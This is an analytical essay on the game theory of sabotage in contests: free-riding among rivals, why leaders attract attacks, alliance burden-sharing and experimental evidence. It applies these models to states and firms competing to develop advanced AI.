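If the operation needs any two of the four rivals to contribute 0.5 each, a rival will contribute only if it believes it has at least a 78 per cent chance of being pivotal, meaning that exactly one of the other three contributes. When the other three all contribute with the same probability, that chance is never more than 44 per cent. So nobody contributes unless the rivals can settle in advance which two will do so. If they can, each of the two has a net gain of 0.14 and no reason to back out, since the operation would fail without its contribution.

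Nöldeke and Peña proved that when the number of required contributors is fixed, a larger group has a lower chance of success and a lower expected payoff per member, even in the best equilibrium in which all members behave alike. They held each member's benefit constant, so the chance of success and the payoff would fall further if that benefit shrank as the group grew.

Group size has a different effect when success requires that no more than a fixed number of members stay out. An export ban works this way if the leader can get what it needs from two suppliers that ignore the ban but not from one. As the number of suppliers grows, so does the number that must take part. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, found that if members give up little enough by taking part, there is a stable outcome in which each member becomes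 more likely to contribute as the group grows. But a large group reaches that outcome only if nearly everyone contributes from the start. Otherwise, contributions fall to zero.

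## Why the leader receives most of the sabotage that does occur

So far the leader has been the only target, but trailing competitors can also sabotage each other. Under the raffle rule, a contestant's gain from cutting a rival's strength by a small percentage is roughly proportional to the contestant's chance of winning multiplied by the rival's. If A, B and C have strengths of 60, 20 and 20, B gains about three times as much from cutting A's strength by a tenth as from cutting C's by a tenth.

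Münster showed that this preference for stronger victims does not depend on the raffle, and he worked out what happens when every contestant acts on it.

### Why damaging the stronger rival helps more

In the simplest version of Münster's model, the best performance wins, and the performance of contestant $i$ is

$$q_i = x_i - \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ji} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is $i$'s productive effort, $s_{ji}$ is the sabotage that $j$ directs at $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. The model has at least three contestants, who know each other's abilities.

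Suppose B can reduce either A's or C's performance by one unit, and A is the stronger of the two. B wins only if it beats both. Damaging C enough to overtake it helps only if B also beats A, which is unlikely. If B instead damages A enough to overtake it, B still has to beat C, which is easier.

To make this exact, let $F(z)$ be the probability that a contestant's luck is below $z$, and $f(z)$ the density of luck at $z$. Let $y_A$ and $y_C$ be B's expected leads over A and C (negative if B trails). For a given amount of luck $\varepsilon$ on B's side, B's gain from destroying a little of each rival's performance is

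$$\text{against A: } f(y_A+\varepsilon)\,F(y_C+\varepsilon) \qquad\qquad \text{against C: } f(y_C+\varepsilon)\,F(y_A+\varepsilon)$$

In each expression, the first factor is the increase in B's chance of beating the victim, and the second is the chance that B beats the other rival too. Since A is stronger than C, $y_A$ is smaller than $y_C$, so B gains more by sabotaging A whenever the ratio $f/F$ falls as its argument rises. Statisticians call such distributions log-concave, and most commonly studied distributions have this property. Without this property, A could be so far ahead that a little damage would hardly ever change who wins.

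Münster used this lemma to show that in every equilibrium of his model, the other contestants sabotage someone with a higher expected performance more than someone with a lower one, unless they sabotage neither. This sabotage narrows the gap between the two but never reverses it.

### How sabotage can cancel a lead

The effect is most extreme in an interior equilibrium, in which every contestant sabotages every rival. Münster proved that each of the $n$ contestants then wins with probability $1/n$, even if some are much more able than others.

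The proof requires damage to be linear, so that each additional unit of sabotage against a rival does as much damage as the one before. It also requires a saboteur's cost to depend only on its total sabotage, not on how it divides that total among its rivals.

If A still had a better chance of winning than C, then B, which sabotages both, could raise its own chance without any extra effort by moving a little sabotage from C to A. B's choice can therefore be its best only if A and C are equally likely to win, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair. For all contestants to be equally likely to win, it is enough that two of them sabotage all their rivals, or that each contestant is sabotaged by at least two others.

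In one example, three contestants compete for a prize of 8. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1, which is a bell-like curve with one long tail. The leader's cost is half the square of its productive effort plus half the square of its total sabotage. The same activities cost each of the two trailing competitors 1.5 times as much.

The leader would win 59 per cent of the time if sabotage were impossible, but with sabotage it wins a third of the time, the same as each trailing competitor. The leader's productive effort is 1.78 and each trailing competitor's is 1.19, but the leader loses 1.09 to sabotage while the others lose 0.49 each. Each trailing competitor aims 0.54 of its 0.59 units of sabotage at the leader.

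The leader ends up worse off than its rivals because it spends more for the same chance of winning. Its expected payoff drops from 2.87 without sabotage to 0.69, while each trailing competitor's rises from 1.07 to 1.35. Münster found that ability lowers the payoff in this way for a broad class of cost functions. The most able people may then decline to compete for a promotion, in which case the firm is certain to promote someone less able.

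Exact equality, though, depends on the saboteur being able to move its effort freely from one victim to another. A saboteur that had to prepare separately for each victim would still sabotage the stronger rival more, but the leader would generally keep part of its advantage. States would probably have to prepare separately, since access to one rival's projects is of little use against another's.

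### The number of contestants sets the amount

Targeting might seem to conflict with free-riding. If every trailing competitor wants to pull the leader down, it is not obvious why a larger field should produce less sabotage. The answer comes from Münster's condition for how much sabotage each contestant chooses. In an interior equilibrium, each one adds sabotage until the gain from another unit equals its cost:

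$$w \int F(\varepsilon)^{n-2}\, f(\varepsilon)^2\, d\varepsilon = \text{cost of one more unit of sabotage}$$

The left-hand side is the prize $w$ times the increase in the chance of winning. Since $F$ is a probability, each additional contestant multiplies the expression inside the integral by a number below one. The gain from sabotage therefore falls as the number of contestants rises, whatever the distribution of luck.

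With Gumbel luck on a scale of 1, the gain is simply $w/n^2$. If the contestants are identical and have the leader's cost function from the example, each one chooses

$$\text{productive effort} = \frac{(n-1)\,w}{n^2}, \qquad \text{total sabotage} = \frac{w}{n^2}$$

The table gives the amounts for a prize of 1. (Münster's results are for three or more contestants, but the formulas also work for two.)

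| Contestants | Productive effort by each | Sabotage by each | Sabotage by all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Five | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

As in Stäbler's model, sabotage falls much faster than productive effort as the number of contestants grows. That number thus determines how much sabotage each contestant carries out, and the contestants' relative strength determines whom each one targets.

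Here, even total sabotage falls as the number of competitors grows. In the earlier example, four rivals with quadratic costs did as much damage in total as one, but the leader's chance of winning was 60 per cent however many rivals it faced. In this case, each new competitor lowers everyone else's chance of winning, including that of any potential victim, so damaging a particular rival is also worth less.

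### When the leader stays ahead

An interior equilibrium does not always exist. Economists call the alternatives corner solutions, in which at least one contestant would choose a negative amount of effort or sabotage but can't go below zero.

One corner solution is no sabotage at all. In the examples above, contestants always do some sabotage because the first bit costs almost nothing. Suppose instead that the prize is 1 and every unit of sabotage, including the first, costs at least 0.05. The first unit is worth about 0.06 to a saboteur among four equal contestants and 0.04 among five. Sabotage therefore occurs with four contestants but not with five, which is the small-number effect that Konrad described.

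In the other kind of corner solution, the trailing competitors direct all their sabotage at one much stronger contestant, who still wins most often. Münster calculated how much stronger that contestant has to be, assuming quadratic costs like those in the example and giving one contestant lower costs than all the rest.

Count the leader's productive effort as 1, and let $r$ be the ratio of a trailing competitor's costs to the leader's. If everyone has the same chance of winning, each trailing competitor's productive effort is $1/r$. Its sabotage is smaller by a factor of $n-1$, because sabotaging one rival is worth that much less than productive effort. But there are $n-1$ trailing competitors, so together they can remove $1/r$ from the leader, however many they are. The leader's own sabotage comes to $1/(n-1)$, and it has to spread this over $n-1$ rivals. The trailing competitors can pull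 the leader down to their level only if

$$1 - \frac{1}{r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}$$

The highest ratio that satisfies this condition is 1.6 with three contestants, 1.8 with four and 1.88 with five, and it approaches 2 in very large contests. A larger field can therefore cancel a slightly larger lead, because the leader's own sabotage holds back each rival less.

Münster draws the opposite conclusion, that corner solutions become more likely as the number of contestants grows. His formulas support this when at least two contestants are strong. With two strong contestants, for instance, the limit falls from 2.5 in a contest of three to 1.83 in a contest of five. With a single leader, it moves the other way. (The result for a single leader also relies on quadratic costs, under which the fall in each trailing competitor's sabotage relative to its productive effort exactly offsets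 the increase in their number.)

Beyond the limit, sabotage reduces the leader's advantage but does not eliminate it. In the example with a prize of 8, suppose the two trailing competitors' costs are twice the leader's instead of 1.5 times. They stop sabotaging each other and direct all their sabotage at the leader, which wins 52 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent without sabotage.

### Which rival attacks which

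Münster's interior equilibrium determines how much sabotage each contestant carries out and suffers, but not who attacks whom. If three equal contestants each carry out 0.11 units of sabotage, each could divide it evenly between the other two, or A could attack only B, B only C, and C only A. Everyone carries out and suffers the same amount of sabotage either way, so nobody has a reason to change. Any mixture of the two patterns is also an equilibrium, so there is a continuum of equilibria.

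A trailing state that never sabotages the leader may be free-riding, or it may be spending just as much on sabotaging another competitor, so observers could misread its behavior. Such patterns are more limited when there is a clear leader. In the example where the trailing competitors' costs are 1.5 times the leader's, each of them aims at least five sixths of its sabotage at the leader in every equilibrium.

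### When somebody else is the better target

A rival can also attract sabotage by being easy to damage. Münster considered contestants who differ in how much performance they lose to each unit of sabotage. In an interior equilibrium, less vulnerable contestants win more often, and productive ability does not affect the chance of winning. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a contestant's chance of winning is inversely proportional to its vulnerability. For example, if one of three contestants loses half as much to each unit of sabotage as the other two, it wins half the time and they each win a quarter of the time. In this model, a leader can raise its chance of winning by improving its security, but extending its lead helps only if the lead becomes too large for its rivals to cancel.

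In *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, Chen (2003) also found that abler members of an organisation are attacked more, and that the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. But in Chen's model, the harm from a further unit of sabotage depends on how much sabotage the victim already suffers from all its rivals. According to Münster, this means that the contestant attacked most is the one with the greatest productive ability relative to its ability to sabotage, whereas in his own model it is simply the one with the greatest productive ability. In Chen's model, a state that excelled at both might therefore be attacked less than a slightly less productive state with little capacity for sabotage. The two models agree if all contestants are equally good at sabotage.

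Whether contestants target the leader also depends on the prizes. Attacking the leader makes sense when only first place counts, but contestants may care more about not coming last. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) mentions the dismissal contests that Jack Welch favoured as head of General Electric, in which the worst performers lost their jobs. In such a contest, a worker near the bottom gains little from damaging a top performer.

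In the raffle where A has a strength of 60 and B and C have 20 each, suppose a second draw from the remaining tickets decides second place. Cutting A's strength by a tenth raises B's chance of winning by 1.3 percentage points, while the same cut to C's raises it by only 0.4. But B comes last 45 per cent of the time, and cutting C's strength reduces this by 2.2 points, compared with 0.8 for cutting A's. If B mainly wants to avoid last place, it should sabotage C.

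Huang and colleagues found that in Münster's type of contest, with three contestants and a single prize, the favourite is the better target. If first and second place pay equally and third place pays less, the weaker opponent is the better target under a common condition on luck. They recommend that firms offer several prizes if they want to identify their best people, because sabotage then falls on weaker contestants instead of levelling everyone's chances. A race among states may not be winner-takes-all either. A state that wants to be one of several powers with advanced AI might worry most about whichever competitor could push it out of that group.

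Sometimes the leader is the only saboteur. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models a knockout contest with two semi-finals and a final, in which the higher spender wins each match. The four players value the prize differently, which represents their differences in ability. Before the semi-finals, each can spend resources to help the weaker player in the other match, which reduces the chance of meeting the stronger one in the final.

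If the strongest player faces the third strongest in one semi-final, and the second strongest faces the weakest in the other, there is an equilibrium in which only the strongest player engages in sabotage. This requires the gap in valuation between the top two to be at least as large as the gap between second and third. The strongest player has the most to gain, because it would much rather meet the weakest player in the final than the second strongest. When the players' valuations are evenly spaced, the strongest spends a quarter of the gap between neighbours on sabotage, and the weakest player wins its semi-final 71 per cent of the time. The strongest player's payoff is 46 per cent higher than it would be without sabotage.

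If the two strongest players meet in the same semi-final, nobody sabotages anyone. Amegashie and Runkel explain this by the fact that sabotage is a public good. The strongest player could use sabotage to make the final easier, but that would make the final equally attractive to the player's current opponent, who would then fight harder to reach it. The opponent's extra effort would cancel out the whole benefit.

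### Why a leader might hold back

Economists often trace the idea that strength attracts attack to the truel, a duel among three people that Martin Shubik analysed in 1954. Suppose that A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C hits half the time. They fire in turn, in an order chosen at random, until one is left. A and B aim at each other because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. C does best to miss on purpose until one of them is dead, since if C killed either, the survivor would shoot at C next. C then survives 52 per cent of the time, A 30 per cent and B 18 per cent. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* notes that the weakest player has the best chance in many settings, especially when players may decline to shoot.

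C free-rides by holding back, which leaves the burden of attacking to the two stronger players. Unlike in a contest with a single leader, whoever removes the strongest player in a truel may become the next target, which is another reason to free-ride.

A contestant who expects to attract sabotage may try not to look like the leader. Gürtler and Münster modelled this with three players and two rounds. In each round, a player can move one step forward for free and can also pay to push one rival back a step. Whoever is furthest ahead at the end wins, and ties are broken at random. If the prize is 100, each act of sabotage costs 5, and a player's two rivals are level with each other, the player's payoff from the second round depends on its lead as follows.

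| Lead before the final round | Payoff to the leader |
|---|---|
| None (all three level) | 28.3 |
| One step | 0 |
| Two steps | 45 |
| Three steps or more | 100 |

A lead of one step is worse than none, because both rivals push the leader back and the leader is certain to lose. So if all three competitors start level, there is an equilibrium in which nobody moves forward in the first round, even though moving is free. A lead of three steps is safe, since the two rivals can push the leader back only two steps.

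With a lead of two steps, the leader depends on its rivals failing to act together. The payoff of 45 applies only if both rivals attack. But neither can catch the leader alone, so there is another equilibrium in which both give up and the leader gets the full 100.

Sabotage in the first round can also reverse the usual pattern and fall mostly on the trailing player. Suppose two players start level and the third is one step behind. If nothing changed before the final round, the two front-runners would receive all the sabotage in that round, and the third player would win half the time. Gürtler and Münster found an equilibrium in which the front-runners prevent this by attacking the third player first. With the same prize and cost, each front-runner does so with 90 per cent probability. On average, they push the third player back 1.8 steps, while each front-runner loses less than a tenth of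 a step.

This small model has other equilibria, including one in which all three players move forward in the first round. Gürtler and Münster consider that one less plausible because it requires players to pass up chances to attack whoever is ahead. They also proved a similar result for any number of players and rounds, under Münster's assumptions about costs and damage. If the final round always gives everyone the same chance of winning, an early lead is worth nothing, and nobody makes any effort before that round.

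They list four conditions for holding back: there is a single prize, there are at least three players, nobody can get out of reach early, and everyone can see who is ahead. The last two are doubtful for AI. A developer that could get beyond its rivals' reach in one jump would have reason to hurry instead, and one whose rivals can't observe its progress directly could keep working and conceal how far it has got. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model of private abilities in which very able players who reveal their strength early suffer more sabotage, even with only two contestants. They also report a later result by Gürtler and Münster that players who suffer psychologically from being attacked may help their rivals in the early rounds, or even sabotage themselves.

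## Which competitor pays: unequal strength, decisive contests and shared danger

In most of the earlier examples, the trailing competitors were equally strong, so nothing about them determined which one would sabotage the leader. Real competitors differ in strength, and under the raffle rule the stronger ones get more of whatever the leader loses. If one of them gains enough, it has reason to sabotage the leader by itself, and the others can leave the sabotage to it.

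### One competitor with enough to gain

Suppose again that the leader has a strength of 60 and the prize is worth 100, but the two trailing competitors have strengths of 30 and 10 instead of 20 each. An operation that costs 1 would take 6 units of strength from the leader. The trailing competitors split the joint gain of 2.55 in proportion to their strength, so the operation is worth 1.91 to the stronger one and 0.64 to the weaker one, whichever of them carries it out. The weaker one would lose 0.36 by paying for it, so it will never act. The stronger one can work this out, and it acts alone because doing so nets it 0.91.

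Two equal rivals would each gain 1.28, so either might wait for the other. If the operation cost 1.5, neither would act, but a rival with a strength of 30 still would.

Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book is quoted earlier on group size, called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to pay for all of it. That member's share of the group's gain must exceed the cost divided by the total gain. With a joint gain of 2.55 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 39 per cent, so the member needs more than about 15.7 of the trailing side's total strength of 40.

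A leader is therefore less safe facing eleven rivals, one with a strength of 20 and ten with a strength of 2 each, than facing four rivals with a strength of 10 each. Konrad's "small number" rule works for equal contestants, but when they are unequal, the size of the largest share matters more than the number of contestants.

One competitor bears the whole cost here because there is only one operation to pay for, but the same thing happens when people can contribute any amount at a constant cost per unit. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Baik and Lee (2025) analysed two regions competing to host something like an airport, which some residents want and others dread because of the noise. Residents can spend money to help or sabotage their own region's bid. In equilibrium, at most one resident of each region spends anything on sabotage, the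 one who would suffer most from the airport, and residents who would suffer even slightly less spend nothing on it.

Rising costs make this result less extreme. In the earlier example with quadratic costs, rivals with strengths of 30 and 10 would remove 1.5 and 0.5 per cent of the leader's strength respectively. The weaker rival now contributes to the sabotage, but the stronger one still bears 90 per cent of the cost and gets 75 per cent of the gain.

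### Who pays for an alliance

States that share an enemy have a similar problem, and there is far more data on their military budgets than on sabotage. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values defence more because it has more to protect. Acting alone, each would buy defence until another unit was no longer worth the price.

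Once they are allies, each also benefits from what the other buys, so both have more than they would pay for and both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the two together have as much as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wants to pay for, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. (The outcome is less extreme if Little Atlantis treats the free protection as extra income and spends part of it on defence.)

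Big Atlantis can't easily bargain its way out of this. It would lose more than its ally would if it stopped paying, so a threat to stop is hard to believe. A trailing competitor with a strength of 30 is in the same position, because it would lose 0.91 by refusing to act.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the argument on 14 members of NATO. In 1964, the members with larger economies tended to spend a larger fraction of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal was the main exception, spending 7.7 per cent despite having the second-smallest economy. Without Portugal, the correlation would have been 0.73.

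Olson and Zeckhauser noted three limits to their theory. Allies have less reason to free-ride when military spending also serves purposes of their own, as it did for Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola. In extreme danger, a state may not cut back at all when its allies do more, as with Britain after the United States mobilised in the Second World War. And if allies split the cost of each additional unit of shared defence by an agreed formula, the large ones need not pay a disproportionate share. NATO paid for its shared pipelines and depots this way, and the smaller economies contributed a larger share of their income than the larger ones did.

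Later tests have given the theory much weaker support. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, list earlier studies that found the pattern up to the late 1960s, did not find it for about the next three decades, and found it again for 1999 to 2010. In their own data for 2009 to 2019, the correlation between the size of an economy and its defence burden was statistically significant only in 2012, and by 2019 it was 0.01. When they adjusted for income per head, it was significant in seven of the eleven years, but it disappeared once they also adjusted for exposed borders. Their measure of exposure is crude, since it rates Canada as highly exposed because of its northern border.

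The political scientist Joshua Alley looked beyond NATO, at 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a site about political research, he found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's economic output were free-riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* found that states with defence partners do spend less, but mainly because cooperation lets them produce security more efficiently, rather than because they are free-riding.

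Zeckhauser still thinks the central finding holds. He cites OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, where Saudi Arabia had to cut production disproportionately to keep the price high for every member. OPEC may resemble a contest more closely than NATO does, because OPEC's members divide a market much as trailing competitors divide the chance of winning that the leader loses.

The NATO figures for 2025 fit both sides of the argument. The United States still paid 59 per cent of the total, the German broadcaster DW reported. But only Poland and the three Baltic states spent at least 3.5 per cent of their income, according to the Estonian research centre ICDS (2026). All four are close to Russia, and the Baltic states are among the smallest economies in the alliance.

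Overall, the evidence that the competitors with the most at stake contribute the most to sabotaging the leader is stronger than the evidence that the largest do. In a contest, the strongest trailing competitor has the most at stake only if the prize is what matters. A weak competitor with particular reason to fear the leader might be the one to act.

### When a small advantage decides the contest

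In a raffle, a contestant with a tenth of the tickets wins a tenth of the time. Many contests are more decisive than this, meaning that the strongest contestant wins more often than its share of the total strength would suggest. Economists usually represent this by raising each strength to a power $r$:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\,r}}{x_1^{\,r} + x_2^{\,r} + \dots + x_n^{\,r}}$$

When $r = 1$, this is the ordinary raffle. As $r$ grows, the strongest contestant becomes almost certain to win. A trailing competitor's share of the gain from sabotage is now its strength raised to the power $r$, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all trailing competitors. The table applies this formula to strengths of 60, 30 and 10 when an operation again takes 6 units from the leader.

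| Power $r$ | Leader's chance beforehand | Gain to the runner-up | Gain to the third competitor | Runner-up's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.91 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 2 | 78% | 3.42 | 0.38 | 90% |
| 4 | 94% | 2.81 | 0.03 | 99% |

As the contest becomes more decisive, sabotaging the leader becomes almost a private good for the runner-up. The third competitor can still free-ride, but it gains very little, so the runner-up keeps nearly all of the benefit.

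This happens only if the trailing competitors are clearly unequal. Two rivals with a strength of 20 each would split the gain evenly at any value of $r$. If their strengths were 21 and 19, even raising them to the tenth power would give the stronger rival only 73 per cent of the gain.

A decisive contest can also protect the leader, because a modest operation may not change the result. At $r = 8$, the operation would be worth only 0.51 to the runner-up, less than it costs.

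In the extreme case, the strongest contestant always wins, so cutting the leader from 60 to 54 achieves nothing. The runner-up has to bring the leader below 30, which takes six operations if each removes 6 units. For a total cost of 6, it then gains the entire prize of 100. If the runner-up had resources for only three operations, it would do better not to start.

The third competitor gains nothing from an attack on the leader alone, since the runner-up would win instead. To win, it would have to bring down both, and it would much rather let the runner-up attack the leader first.

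The third competitor may even want to protect the leader. Suppose it would suffer badly if the runner-up won, perhaps because the runner-up is a hostile neighbour, but would suffer no special harm if the leader won. In the ordinary raffle, the operation raises the third competitor's own chance of winning by 0.64 percentage points and the runner-up's by 1.91. If the extra harm from a runner-up victory exceeds 33, the operation leaves the third competitor worse off even when somebody else pays for it. At $r = 2$ this threshold falls to 11, and when the strongest always wins, any extra harm is enough. A bystander in a decisive contest may therefore oppose sabotage rather than free-ride on it.

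### A prize to divide and a danger to share

In the cases discussed so far, trailing competitors want to stop the leader only because they might win the prize themselves. They may also face a shared danger, and unlike the prize, safety from that danger does not have to be divided.

Suppose every trailing competitor loses 100 if the leader wins, in addition to missing the prize. In the ordinary raffle, the operation lowers the leader's chance of winning by 2.55 percentage points, so it is worth another 2.55 to each trailing competitor, however many there are. The table assumes that the trailing competitors are equally strong and that the operation costs 1.

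| Trailing competitors | Gain from the prize, each | Gain from less danger, each | Net result for one that pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.55 | 2.55 | +4.11 |
| Two | 1.28 | 2.55 | +2.83 |
| Four | 0.64 | 2.55 | +2.19 |
| Eight | 0.32 | 2.55 | +1.87 |

Without the danger, none of four rivals would act. With it, any one of a hundred would be willing to act alone.

Olson similarly distinguished "exclusive" benefits, whose supply is fixed, like the extra revenue that firms can earn from a high price, from "inclusive" benefits, which expand to serve newcomers. He observed that firms in a market want fewer competitors, while a lobbying group usually welcomes new members. Trailing competitors have both motives, since each would like the others to drop out of the race for the prize but has no such reason to object to more states sharing its fear of the leader.

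Competitors still free-ride, because each prefers that somebody else act, but without dilution this protects the leader much less. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, where the operation cost 0.25, the chance that nobody acted was 29 per cent with four rivals and 76 per cent with eight. The shared danger reduces these figures to 3 and 6 per cent, and the chance never exceeds 10 per cent, whatever the group's size.

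If the cost of sabotage rises with the square of the amount, four rivals now remove about 10 per cent of the leader's strength between them, instead of 2 per cent. This is still a quarter of what would be best for the four as a group, because each ignores the safety it provides to the other three.

When competitors are unequal, shared danger makes both more willing to act, but it can also make it unclear which of them will. With strengths of 30 and 10, a cost of 1 and no shared danger, only the stronger competitor has reason to act, so it is certain to. Once both also fear the leader, the operation is worth 4.47 to the stronger competitor and 3.19 to the weaker. Either would now act if it had to, so each can hope that the other will. If they cannot coordinate and choose at random as in the mixed equilibrium, there is a 7 per cent chance that neither acts.

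### When any winner would be dangerous

The calculation above assumes that only the leader's victory is dangerous. If each competitor instead loses 100 whenever anyone else wins, then avoiding that loss is the same as winning, which in effect doubles the prize. Each of four equal rivals would gain 1.28 from the operation and would be willing to act, but each of eight would gain only 0.64 and none would be willing. The benefit is again fully diluted among the rivals, because an increase in one trailing competitor's chance of winning does not reduce the danger to the others.

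Sabotage does even less if the danger comes from the technology itself and a competitor's victory would be just as harmful. As long as somebody wins, sabotaging the leader only shifts the chance of causing the disaster to the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to advanced AI in which the winner takes nearly everything and everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Even a player that fully accounts for its own loss in a catastrophe deploys its system too early, because it ignores the equal loss to the other player. A runner-up that inherits the lead would presumably also be tempted to deploy too early.

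*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some of these risks, in which no human group ends up in control, increase when AI development is faster and less cautious. On this view, sabotage reduces those risks only if it makes development slower or more cautious.

Delay can still be valuable if the competitors use it to make the technology safer. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any firm adds to a common risk of disaster. If sabotage reduces total research in such a race, everybody benefits, and the benefit does not shrink as the number of competitors grows. But the trailing firms would have to refrain from doing more research to make up the difference. This restraint appears fragile in the model when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities. A longer lag before deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes abandoning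 restraint more attractive.

A trailing competitor that fears the outcome whoever wins therefore has limited reason to sabotage the leader unless it is also prepared to slow down. It has much more reason to do so if it fears only a win by the leader.

### What the saboteur pays and the bystander does not

Chowdhury and Gürtler count punishment for detected sabotage and the expense of hiding it among the downsides of sabotage. The competitor that commits the sabotage bears both alone.

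In the earlier example, the trailing competitors have strengths of 30 and 10. The stronger one cuts the leader's strength from 60 to 54, and the leader finds out and destroys a tenth of the saboteur's strength in return. The strengths are now 54, 27 and 10. The saboteur's chance of winning has fallen from 30 to 29.7 per cent, and it has also spent 1 on the operation. The leader's chance has fallen only from 60 to 59.3 per cent. The weaker trailing competitor, which did nothing, has seen its chance rise from 10 to 11 per cent because the sabotage and the retaliation each weakened one of its rivals.

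If the leader always retaliates in this way when it identifies the saboteur, the operation is worthwhile only if the chance of being identified is below about 41 per cent. Harsher retaliation would lower this threshold. A competitor that can conceal its part, or that has little for the leader to damage, may therefore be a more likely saboteur than a stronger one that is easy to identify and hurt.

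The saboteur also gives up effort it could have put into building its own strength. Suppose each trailing competitor has 1 to spend, and can either take 6 units of strength from the leader or add 2 units to its own. Whatever the other one does, the runner-up does better by sabotaging and the third competitor by building. The strengths become 54, 30 and 12. The runner-up's chance of winning rises by 1.25 percentage points, while the third competitor's rises by 2.5 for the same money. If the money could add 3 units instead of 2, the runner-up would build too, and nobody would sabotage the leader.

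A saboteur that cares only about its own payoff should not mind that the bystander does better. But if the contest continues, the third competitor may overtake a runner-up that works year after year to hold back the leader.

Private benefits give a state more reason to sabotage the leader, as they did for Portugal. An export ban, for example, might slow the leader and also protect a domestic industry. A state that gains such a benefit has reason to act even when the increase in its own chance of winning would not be enough to justify acting.

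## What experiments and field data show

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers record every choice, and from sport, where referees record fouls. Chowdhury and Gürtler found hardly any field data from elsewhere. An early exception is a 1998 survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey, who found that workers helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance.

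A direct test of free-riding would let contestants choose their victims, charge them for each act of sabotage and vary the number of contestants. The three studies that come closest each lack one of these features.

### Larger contests

Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number of contestants in a 2008 laboratory experiment and found no effect on sabotage, but the result provides little evidence about free-riding. As Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, each act of sabotage reduced the output of every opponent, so no bystander gained from it. Stäbler adds that, in theory, group size should not have affected sabotage in that experiment.

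In Stäbler's own experiment, 196 people stayed in the same groups of three or five for 35 rounds. In each round they received 200 points, which they could spend on effort or sabotage in a contest for a prize of another 200 points (18 euros). A computer randomly chose which of them took part. In 20 of the rounds, participants said beforehand what they would spend for each possible number of contestants, so Stäbler could compare the same person's choices in contests of different sizes.

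Participants sabotaged less in larger contests, but the decline was much smaller than in theory. In equilibrium, a contestant spends 49 points on sabotage when there are two contestants and about 8 when there are five, an average drop of nearly 14 points per added contestant. Stäbler estimates that the actual drop was about 5 points. Participants spent less than the equilibrium amount in contests of two and more in contests of three, four and five.

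This excess adds up because each additional contestant is another saboteur. In equilibrium, the total sabotage against each contestant falls from 49 points in a contest of two to 31 in a contest of five, but in the experiment it rose. Stäbler therefore doubts that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon and advises organisers who can choose and announce the number of contestants to keep it small.

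Spite may explain part of the excess sabotage. In a separate task, Stäbler measured how many of another person's points each participant destroyed, and those who destroyed more also sabotaged more in the contest. Sabotage hit every rival at once, so a spiteful person did more harm per point spent in a larger group. Larger groups would not offer this attraction if each act could hit only one rival, which is the case that matters most for free-riding on attacks against a leader.

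Participants also made choices without knowing how many others would take part, which is probably closer to the position of states. When each person had a 75 per cent chance of taking part, average sabotage in the later rounds was 37 points in groups of three and 21 in groups of five. The equilibrium amounts are 30 and 14, so sabotage was higher than predicted but fell with group size by almost exactly the predicted amount. When the chance was 25 per cent, sabotage should have risen with group size, because a contestant in a larger group is more likely to have at least one opponent, but Stäbler found no significant change.

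Unlike the participants in Stäbler's experiment, users of Threadless, a website that holds weekly T-shirt design contests, could target a particular competitor. They rated each other's designs from zero to five stars, and the company chose winners from among the highest-rated designs. *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019) analysed 38 million ratings by about 75,000 people in 511 of these contests, which averaged 407 entries each. A low rating for one design helps all the others, so it is a public good of the kind Konrad described.

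To separate sabotage from honest criticism, Riedl and colleagues compared each person's ratings of designs in weeks when that person was competing and weeks when they were not. They also compared competitors' and non-competitors' ratings of the same design. They counted it as sabotage if competing made people more likely to give a rival zero stars.

On average, competing made designers 0.8 percentage points less likely to give their rivals a zero-star rating. Riedl and colleagues nevertheless report more sabotage in larger contests, contrary to Konrad's prediction. They estimate that competing made a zero-star rating 1.2 points less likely in the smallest contests and 0.4 points less likely in the largest. Designers were therefore less lenient towards their rivals in large contests, but on average they did not sabotage them in contests of any size.

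The Threadless result is also weak evidence against free-riding because giving a zero-star rating takes only a click and perhaps causes some guilt. When sabotage is this easy, even one four-hundredth of the gain may be enough to motivate it.

Designers were far more eager to help themselves than to harm others. Three quarters of them rated their own designs, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars. This fits the earlier argument that contestants in a large field prefer to improve their own position. But designers could promote themselves with a single click, whereas marking down every rival would have taken hundreds.

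### Attacks on stronger rivals

There is better evidence that contestants single out stronger rivals. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004) had 90 students in Bonn compete in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. Each round, a player could sabotage either rival, both or neither. Sabotage raised the victim's cost of effort. The players then chose their effort, and a raffle decided the winner.

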